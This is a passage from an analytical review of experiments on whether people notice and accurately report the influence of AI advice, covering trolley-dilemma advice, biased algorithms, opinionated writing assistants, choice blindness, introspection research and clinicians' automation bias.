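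The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States and gave each one a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

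People approved of the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority's judgement. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes.

### Why the 80% proves little by itself

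Most people might have been right to say that they would have judged the same without the advice. Suppose that half of all people would approve of the sacrifice without advice. One hundred people read an argument for it, which changes 20 answers from no to yes, so 70 approve. Another hundred read an argument against it, which changes 20 answers from yes to no, so 30 approve. In each group, 80% would have given the same answer without the advice.

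A better test uses what each person's answer implies about her unadvised judgement. If someone approves and says she would have judged the same, she is claiming that she would have approved without advice, and if she says she would have judged differently, she is claiming that she would have disapproved. The table totals these claims for two cases, one where the 20 people in each group whose judgement the advice changed are the ones who say so, and one where a random 20% of each group say so.

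| | Read argument for | Read argument against | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve after the advice | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Say they would have judged the same | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Claim they would have approved anyway, if the right people report a change | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Claim they would have approved anyway, if random people report a change | 62 | 38 | 24 |

In the last row, 14 of the 70 approvers in the first group say they would have disapproved, and 6 of the 30 disapprovers say they would have approved, which gives 62 approvers (70 − 14 + 6).

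People were randomly assigned to read one argument or the other, so without it the two groups would have approved about equally often. If people report accurately, their claims about what they would have done should be about the same in both groups. If the claims differ in the direction of the advice, people have understated its influence, and if they differ in the opposite direction, people have overstated it. Krügel and colleagues had no unassisted group, but this test doesn't need one.

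The claims should not have depended on the advice at all, but in their data they still did, in both dilemmas and whichever adviser people thought they had. The claims looked much like the actual judgements. The advice had a significantly smaller effect on the claims than on the judgements in only one of the four comparisons, the bridge dilemma with the moral adviser. Each comparison had about 190 people on average, so the researchers could have missed moderate reductions in the other three.

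This is stronger evidence than the 80%, though it still concerns groups, so it doesn't show which people misreported and would miss errors that cancelled out. It also can't distinguish people who didn't know the advice had swayed them from people who knew but wouldn't say so.

Only 67% of participants said that the others would have made the same judgement without advice, which suggests that people think they are harder to sway than others. Similarly, 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants. However, the 67% and the 80% measure slightly different things. The question about "the others" treats them as a group, so someone who expects three quarters of them to have judged the same has no obviously correct answer. Even if people do see themselves as unusually independent, they could be judging themselves correctly and underestimating everyone else.

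### The participants who were left out

The results above come from 767 of the 1,851 participants. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants who had given them the advice and what it was, then excluded the 59% who got at least one answer wrong. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the results. But it can still undermine the comparison, because random assignment makes the groups alike only before people read the advice, and excluding people based on their answers afterwards can make the groups differ.

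Suppose the advice influences nobody, and half of each group approves of the sacrifice. Suppose also that 50% of people answer both questions correctly if the advice matched their own view, but only 30% do if it didn't, perhaps because they skimmed an argument they disliked. Of 100 approvers and 100 disapprovers who read the argument for the sacrifice, 50 approvers and 30 disapprovers remain, so 62.5% of those left approve. Of those left after reading the argument against it, 37.5% approve.

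The advice would appear to make a difference of 25 percentage points even though it had no effect. People's claims about what they would have decided would show the same difference, and every claim would be true. Comparing exclusion rates between the groups wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 40% of people would remain in both, close to the 41% in the actual experiment.

The article gives no evidence that people's memories worked this way, and many experiments without such exclusions have found that AI advice changes answers. But the test of counterfactual reports depends on the two groups being alike, so the safest analysis would include all 1,851 people. Including those who hadn't paid attention would make the effect of the advice look smaller, but it wouldn't create a false difference.

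### Feeling most influenced by the algorithm that was right

Researchers can also give the same person several advisers and ask how much each influenced her. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used this method with 120 people, who watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right.

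Each person first made 30 estimates alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always right. A second was never too low and overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. A third was about as far off on average but erred in both directions. On every trial, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they couldn't copy it. The researchers therefore measured what people had learned from the algorithm's earlier answers, an influence that the weight of advice would not capture.

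In the table, bias is how much too high people's estimates were on average, and error is how far off they were in either direction.

| | Bias | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

In Glickman and Sharot's study, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate and a biased one made them more biased. At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher than the biased one's. But Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced people equally, and concluded that people were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect.

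The claim that the influences were equal depends on putting a fall in error and a rise in bias on the same scale. The raw changes of 1.55 points for error and 2.04 for bias look similar, but a point of error isn't equivalent to a point of bias. Someone who raises every estimate by two points becomes two points more biased, but her error may hardly change if half of her estimates were too low.

In one of their two methods, the researchers divided each change by its starting value. On the group averages, error fell by about 10% and bias rose by about 330%. The bias figure is so large because people started with almost no bias, and for individuals whose starting bias was near zero, the result can be very large in either direction. The researchers found no significant difference between the two relative changes, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.44 to 1.90 times the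 starting value. Error fell by only about 0.10 times its starting value, so that interval is far too wide to show that the influences were equal.

The other method converted each person's results with the three algorithms to standard scores, which give the distance from that person's own average in standard deviations. These scores measure how clearly the biased algorithm stood out in its effect on bias, and how clearly the accurate one stood out in its effect on error. The two scores were almost exactly equal, but standard scores don't show how large the changes were. If a person's bias rose by 0, 0 and 1 points with the three algorithms, and their error fell by 0, 0 and 10 points, the 1-point rise and the 10-point fall would get the same top score.

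Participants may also have been thinking of a different kind of influence. On each trial, before seeing the algorithm's answer, they chose how much weight to give that answer and their own estimate in a joint answer. If they sensibly gave the accurate algorithm the most weight, they could truthfully say that it had influenced their responses most.

Comparing the biased and noisy algorithms avoids the problem of scale. The biased one made people's estimates significantly more biased than the noisy one did, and the noisy one had no detectable effect on bias or error. Yet participants did not rate the biased algorithm as significantly more influential. They may have noticed a little, since the confidence interval for the difference in ratings ran from −0.05 to 0.52 points. People's estimates rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale, so the bias was hard to notice, and an answer of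 "not much" would have been roughly accurate.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People may find an AI's influence hardest to recognise when its suggestions become part of their own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations whenever they paused. These came from a version of the language model GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

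People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a sentence that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted people by similar amounts in the other direction.

The researchers then asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

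| | Assistant shared their opinion | Assistant opposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had influenced them | 34% | About 20% |

The first row suggests that many people missed an obvious slant, since 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might still have agreed with the statement, so these figures may understate how many people noticed.

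The second row is weaker evidence. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that most people were unaware of the assistant's effect on their writing, but the assistant may not have affected most people much. In the survey, a rise from 35% to 45% requires only about one person in ten to have switched to that answer, and more than one in ten reported an influence. The effect on the writing was larger, so the assistant must have affected either more people or a few people greatly. To show that people were unaware, the researchers would need evidence that those who denied any influence had also shifted. The reports did partly match behaviour, because people who shared the assistant's opinion accepted more of its suggestions and were also more likely to say it had influenced them.

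The paper's method provides a test like the one in the trolley experiment. The researchers waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because asking earlier might have made people feel committed to their answers. Participants were randomly assigned an assistant, so their true earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the opinions they remembered had shifted by 14% of a standard deviation, depending on the assistant. Each assistant shifted people's current opinions by about 20% of a standard deviation relative to those who wrote alone. Some people seem to have remembered an opinion they acquired during the task as one they already held.

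The same remembered opinions determined who counted as sharing the assistant's view. Someone the assistant had persuaded could therefore be counted among those who had agreed with it all along, which makes the differences between the table's columns less reliable.

A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), used more contentious topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. It included two experiments with 2,582 people in all, and attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that about three quarters of participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

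PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that views shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants could truthfully have said that they wrote every word themselves and still have been swayed. The shift is notable because this group probably included many people who disagreed with the assistant. The act of writing seems to matter too, since the suggestions had a stronger effect in the assistant than when participants only read them as text.

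The researchers also warned some people about the bias, either before or after they used the assistant. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". To correct for an assistant's influence afterwards, people need to know roughly what they would have thought without it. The failure of the later warning suggests that they didn't know this, or that they had adopted the new opinion and saw nothing to correct.

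### When people did report the influence

*Annie, Are You Okay?* shows that people can report an AI's influence when it is stronger. Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for whichever of the six possible rankings the researchers had assigned it in advance, regardless of the participant's own choice. All six rankings were defensible, so moving towards the chatbot's was not a mistake.

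The chatbot used the same facts about the companies with everyone, but for half of the participants it tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their occupation, income or household. The table compares the two halves. Movement is how much closer a participant's second ranking was to the chatbot's than their first. The distance between two rankings is the number of places each company's position differs, added up across the companies. The most anyone could move was 4.

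| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the chatbot's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liked it (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |

Tailoring raised the influence people reported feeling by 0.41 standard deviations and the movement in their judgements by about 0.32, so the two rose by similar amounts. People's opinions of the chatbot did not change significantly on any of seven measures, including the last three in the table. Asking people directly about influence therefore revealed the chatbot's extra influence, which questions about trust or quality would not have revealed.

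Several features of the experiment may have made the influence easier to notice. Participants' first ranking stayed on the screen beside the chatbot's during the conversation. The chatbot argued openly for its own ranking, and participants could still see the conversation when they ranked the companies again. They also noticed the tailoring. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how far the advice drew on their personal circumstances at 5.57 when it did and 3.39 when it didn't. Participants may therefore have reported being influenced because they noticed the chatbot using their personal details, rather than because they were aware of any change in their judgement.

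People who noticed the chatbot's influence were still influenced by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* compares this result with studies in which people knew that an AI had written or personalised a message and were persuaded anyway. In this task, though, people who found the chatbot's argument convincing had no particular reason to resist it.

### Felt and actual movement in the same person

These comparisons are between group averages. Tailoring could have raised both average felt influence and average movement even if the people who felt most influenced weren't the ones who moved most. The paper's main analyses do not correlate felt influence with movement, but two of them are relevant to the question.

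People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's tended to move further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. This is partly automatic, because people who already agreed with the chatbot had no room to move closer. If people's reports of influence closely matched how far they moved, those who started further away should also have felt more influenced. But the correlation between starting distance and felt influence was 0.12, and not statistically significant. If distance affected felt influence only through movement, these figures would imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between felt influence and actual movement (0.12 ÷ 0.40), though the uncertainty in the 0.12 alone would allow anything from about 0 to 0.6.

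The researchers also compared people by investing experience. The 152 who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors felt more influenced than the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert (5.14 compared with 4.29). They also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking (1.40 compared with 0.96), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The less experienced investors seem to have been right that the chatbot influenced them more.

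Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, made a more direct comparison. They asked 278 people to rate four products sold on Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash. People rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they hadn't yet seen. The researchers could therefore measure how far each source moved each person's rating. Participants then ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness.

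The sources people ranked as more helpful had generally changed their ratings more, but the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.25. The correlations were about the same for the AI summaries as for the reviews, so by this measure people were no worse at recognising the AI's influence. But in about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the AI summary even though the summary had changed their rating more, while they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them.

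Some of this imbalance was bound to appear, because people ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, which left few chances to give the summary too much credit. The researchers also asked about helpfulness, which isn't the same as influence. Someone who raises her rating of a camera after reading a glowing summary may leave it unchanged after finding four customers who agree. She can still truthfully say the reviews helped her more, because they gave her a reason to believe the summary.

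## Do wrong reports show poor self-knowledge or poor questions?

The trolley and moving-dots experiments suggest that people often misreport how AI advice affected them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether such mistakes occur because people can't observe the causes of their own judgements or because researchers ask poor questions. Some people may also know they relied on the AI but prefer not to admit it. Others may have good reasons to follow an AI they know makes mistakes, in which case their reports may be accurate.

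### Guessing the cause of one's own choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

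Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they reached it, though it may feel like looking inward. If so, their explanations should be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Outsiders who know only the circumstances should be able to guess the causes just as well.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

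| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it equally well. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. But these correlations use averages, so they don't show whether each reader's report matched her own ratings.

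If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an overseer who describes the AI's influence on her is giving her theory of how AI influences people. That would explain why investors reported the influence of a chatbot that openly argued with them, while many people who wrote with an opinionated assistant did not report its influence. An argument is a more obvious reason to change one's mind than a suggested phrase. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students estimated how people would behave in three experiments after learning what one participant had done. They reported relying moderately on this information every time, whether it had influenced their estimates heavily or not at all.

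The tissue experiments fit the theory less well. People who accepted more wrong labels also reported following the AI more, whereas if everyone had used the same theory about AI, they would all have given much the same answer. They must have known something about their own behaviour, even if it was only how often they had agreed with the label. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know some private facts, including what they were paying attention to.

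### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything people said afterwards. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices.

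Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI-written answers, a kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked them to justify the choice. People caught 9% of the swaps. Eleven caught at least one, and another nine caught none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have noticed and said nothing, or worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think back. Similarly, an overseer who says afterwards that she noticed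 the AI's errors may not have recognised any of them in time.

Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give good reasons for a decision they didn't make, so an overseer's convincing explanation of a diagnosis is weak evidence that she reached it independently of the AI. But choice blindness is mainly a failure to remember what one chose, so it doesn't directly show whether people know why they chose it.

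### No earlier answer to compare with

Even people with a perfect memory may be unable to tell whether advice influenced them if it appeared together with the case, because they have no change of mind to remember. A "positive" label may lead the tissue volunteer to look for dark cells, and she will find about 1,000 of them on the screen. Afterwards she remembers examining the sample, seeing many dark cells and pressing "positive". Someone who misjudged the same sample without a label could have the same memories.

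Having an earlier opinion doesn't always help people notice that they have changed their minds either, unless somebody recorded it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote an essay against their own views and came to agree with it more. When asked what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People who wrote with the opinionated assistant seem to have made a similar mistake.

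### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are attending to if they are asked while it is still in mind. They cite Dulany and O'Connell's analysis of an experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Reports become less trustworthy when people have to reconstruct their thinking. After many similar decisions, the memories interfere with one another. Practised steps also become automatic and leave little to remember, so a volunteer who has fallen into the habit of copying labels may have nothing to report about the fiftieth label. If researchers ask her in general how she did the task, she has to work out an answer, perhaps from her ideas about how people ought to do it. If they ask what she would have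 done in different circumstances, she can't answer from memory because those circumstances never occurred.

Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked questions of these kinds, or asked them too late. They also warn that a person can answer "yes" to a leading question without remembering anything. A volunteer who assumes all AI makes mistakes may say she noticed some even if she didn't. But if researchers ask her to describe one, and she says the AI called samples positive when most of their cells were light, she almost certainly saw the errors.

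*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) gives four tests for any measure of awareness. One is reliability, which has a different meaning here from the statistical one used earlier.

| Test | What it requires | "Did you notice any errors?" at the end of the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Things that don't affect behaviour shouldn't affect the answer | The question hints that there were errors, and "yes" makes a person look attentive |
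| Relevance | The question should concern only what matters to the behaviour | It asks about the AI's errors in general, but rejecting a wrong label requires recognising that particular one |
| Immediacy | People should answer during the task or as soon as possible afterwards | In the tissue experiments they answered after dozens of decisions |
| Sensitivity | People should have the best conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had when deciding | The samples and labels are no longer on the screen |

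The question does badly on all four, but it is hard to fix. Showing sample 31 to the volunteer again would help her remember it, but would also give her a second chance to spot an error she had missed. Asking about every label as it appears avoids that problem, but may prompt her to check labels she would otherwise have copied.

Newell and Shanks also dispute what the stockings experiment shows. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would end up with the pair on the far right. They would then be correct to say they had chosen by quality, because position affected only the order in which they compared the pairs. To show people didn't know how they had chosen, the researchers would have had to ask them whether they had compared the pairs one after another.

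The same defence works for the tissue volunteer. If the label made her look for dark cells, and the dark cells persuaded her, she can truthfully say that she judged by the cells. Her self-knowledge may be fine, but her answer won't help an organisation that wants to know whether the AI changed her decision.

### Better questions get better answers

How well people seem to know their own judgement depends on how it is measured. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the importance they said they gave to various facts correlated only 0.34 with the importance implied by their decisions. But Reilly and Doherty found that people who did poorly on this standard measure could often recognise a description of their own way of judging among descriptions of other people's. In a similar test ten months after making their decisions, doctors put their own description among their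 top three out of twelve 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

More recently, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave each feature of the options with the weights that best explained their choices. Average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times the rate expected by chance.

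Given these results, the claim that people have little or no insight into their judgements looks too strong. But better wording can't fix every question. The trolley participants had made only one judgement, so they weren't mixing up a long series of decisions. They failed on a question about what they would have decided without the advice. Ericsson and Simon would also have expected them to be unable to answer that from memory. Both sides of the old dispute therefore give the same reason for caution about counterfactual reports, namely that people have to infer them.

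### The wish to look independent

People may know they relied on an AI but deny it to make a good impression, a tendency called social desirability bias. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, about 60% said they used it themselves, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. When asked to explain the gap, other students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

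As KQED points out, the students may also have overestimated how much their peers used AI. Whether people understate or overstate their own use probably depends on the setting. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggests that employees may exaggerate their use if their employer encourages it, and Imas agrees that context matters.

Stronger evidence that people care about looking independent is that some give up accuracy for it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with an AI's help. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog had told all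 of them that the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time.

The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog later had some of them rate one another, they marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner. If people will risk better-paid work to hide their reliance on an AI, some will surely understate it in a questionnaire, where doing so usually carries no penalty. The same wish to look good could lead them to say that they noticed errors, so an overseer who had copied every recommendation could report that she had been vigilant and independent.

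Promising anonymity may not solve the problem. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias in surveys, reports that common remedies can fail by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive.

### Following an AI one knows to be fallible

A person can notice that an AI makes mistakes and still be right to follow it. Suppose an overseer chooses between two answers and would be right 70% of the time alone. The AI is right five times in six, and she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

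| What she does | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the AI | 70% |
| Rejects one recommendation in six at random | 72% |
| Follows every recommendation | 83% |

She knows that a sixth of the recommendations are wrong, but if she rejected a sixth of them, most of the ones she rejected would be correct. Her best policy is to accept them all. If she then reports that she noticed the AI's unreliability and followed it every time, both statements are true and neither shows poor self-knowledge. Almog's freelancers were in a somewhat similar position, since switching to the AI's answer less often made them less accurate.

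Following the AI can also save effort. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile for her only if:

value of a right answer × (accuracy when she checks − AI's accuracy) > cost of checking

If checking would raise her accuracy from 83% to 85%, it isn't worth much work unless mistakes are very costly.

Sensible reliance explains the tissue results less well. People working alone were more accurate than the AI, so volunteers could not justify copying its labels by saying it was usually better than they were. They could still say that copying saved effort, which is a fair reason for a poorly paid volunteer but a bad one for someone employed to catch errors. Sensible reliance also can't explain why people kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off.

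To rely on an AI sensibly, people need a fair idea of their own ability. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt the tissue task to test these explanations against one another. They would vary the label and the mixture of cells independently, so that the two disagreed on many kinds of sample. They could then use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly the label influenced each person, without asking anyone for a first answer.

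After each decision, people would say whether they thought the label was wrong and how much they had relied on it. Some would earn a bonus for accurate reports. The researchers would know which labels were wrong and could compare each person's reported reliance with the label's estimated influence on that person. Another group would work with an AI that made no errors, a control that the original experiments lacked. A third group would answer only at the end, in case answering after each decision changed how people did the task.

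| Explanation | Reports given after each decision | Effect of paying for accurate reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited self-knowledge | Match the label's influence poorly, and outsiders could guess as well | Small |
| Poor questions | Match it much better than answers given at the end | Small |
| Wish to look independent | Understate reliance | Reported reliance rises towards the true level |
| Sensible reliance | Admit to following labels despite doubts | Small |

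Paying people for correct decisions would test sensible reliance further. People who had been copying labels to save effort would probably start checking them, since checking works well in this task. Several explanations could be true at once, so the results might not match any single row.

In the closest study that Newell and Shanks describe, by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), people learned to predict an outcome from several cues and rated on every trial how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings correlated strongly with each cue's influence on their predictions, as estimated by regression. Asking for the ratings did not change their overall accuracy. In a later study by Speekenbrink and Shanks, some cues became more or less useful during the task, and people accurately reported how their reliance on them had changed.

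Studies of AI advice have used other parts of the design. The experiments with film questions recorded people's confidence after each question and paid some of them for correct answers. The London face-recognition study used a system that was never wrong.

Lagnado's results support the view that earlier studies used poor questions, but they may not fully apply to AI advice. The cues were pieces of evidence that people had to combine, whereas an AI's recommendation is a complete answer that they can copy without weighing any evidence. People may also be more embarrassed to admit copying an answer than using a cue.

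## Are professionals better at noticing errors and reporting their reliance?

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or people recruited online. A radiologist knows more about X-rays than a volunteer knows about simulated tissue, so she should find it easier to see that a recommendation is wrong. She might also know better how much the AI affected her, though her training did not teach her to observe her own decisions. Researchers have often measured how well professionals catch an AI's errors but have rarely checked what professionals say about their own reliance.

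### Accepting half the errors, or hardly relying at all

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Participants read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was correct.

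The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. However, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.98 and a criterion of about 0.49, so participants could partly distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones but leaned towards accepting.

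The average ratings don't show that participants sensed the errors and accepted them anyway. Suppose each participant rated the recommendations they accepted 2.3 points higher than the ones they rejected, whether or not the recommendations were right. Participants accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so the average rating would be (0.835 − 0.50) × 2.3, or about 0.77 points, higher for the right ones, even if nobody accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues also say that their results don't establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them.

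Dermatologists seem to behave very differently. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 of them to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". They rated each image without help, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI was wrong about five images.

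| First answer | AI's recommendation | Decisions | What the dermatologists did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | Stayed right on 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | Corrected 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | Became wrong on 82 (14%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | Stayed wrong on 543 |

Their relative AI reliance was therefore only 0.10, while their relative self-reliance was 0.86. Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists moved significantly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but the average weight of advice rounds to 0.1 for both. The dermatologists also gave up a slightly larger share of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so the table doesn't show much discernment either. That comparison is rough because the researchers counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who became unsure could count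 as having switched.

The dermatologists relied so little on the AI that their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although the AI was right on 79% of the images.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the dermatologists were specialists judging images from their own field. The measures also differ. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the nurses. But 49% of the dermatologists' answers were already wrong before they saw the advice, so the AI added only about seven percentage points. The nurses gave no first answers and had no unassisted comparison group, so nobody knows how many of their 374 errors the AI caused.

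### What experience adds

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
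| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so an evaluation using only right suggestions would have missed the benefit of experience. But even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, a measure of automation bias was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Values above 1 mean that the AI misled participants.

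Experienced people may reject more wrong advice because they recognise it, or because they reject more advice of every kind. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives some evidence for the second explanation. When professors of ear medicine disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents' in 14 of 30 and the junior residents' in 8 of 48. Knowledge seems to have helped the senior residents choose when to disagree, but the professors' extra scepticism had no clear benefit.

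In Küper and colleagues' study, too, dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI. Yet those with more than five years' experience were barely more accurate on their own than those with less (64.1% compared with 63.5%). Across medicine, experts seem more consistent in their opinions of AI than in their use of it. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), four of five studies found that experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did, while ten studies of how expertise affected how clinicians used AI gave mixed results.

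Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to separate knowledge from willingness to say yes. Their 290 participants, recruited online, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant recognising a theme that was present, so the criterion measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes.

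People who worked alone were reluctant to say yes, with a criterion of about 1.16. A simple recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but received no recommendation, needed about as much evidence to say yes as those who worked alone.

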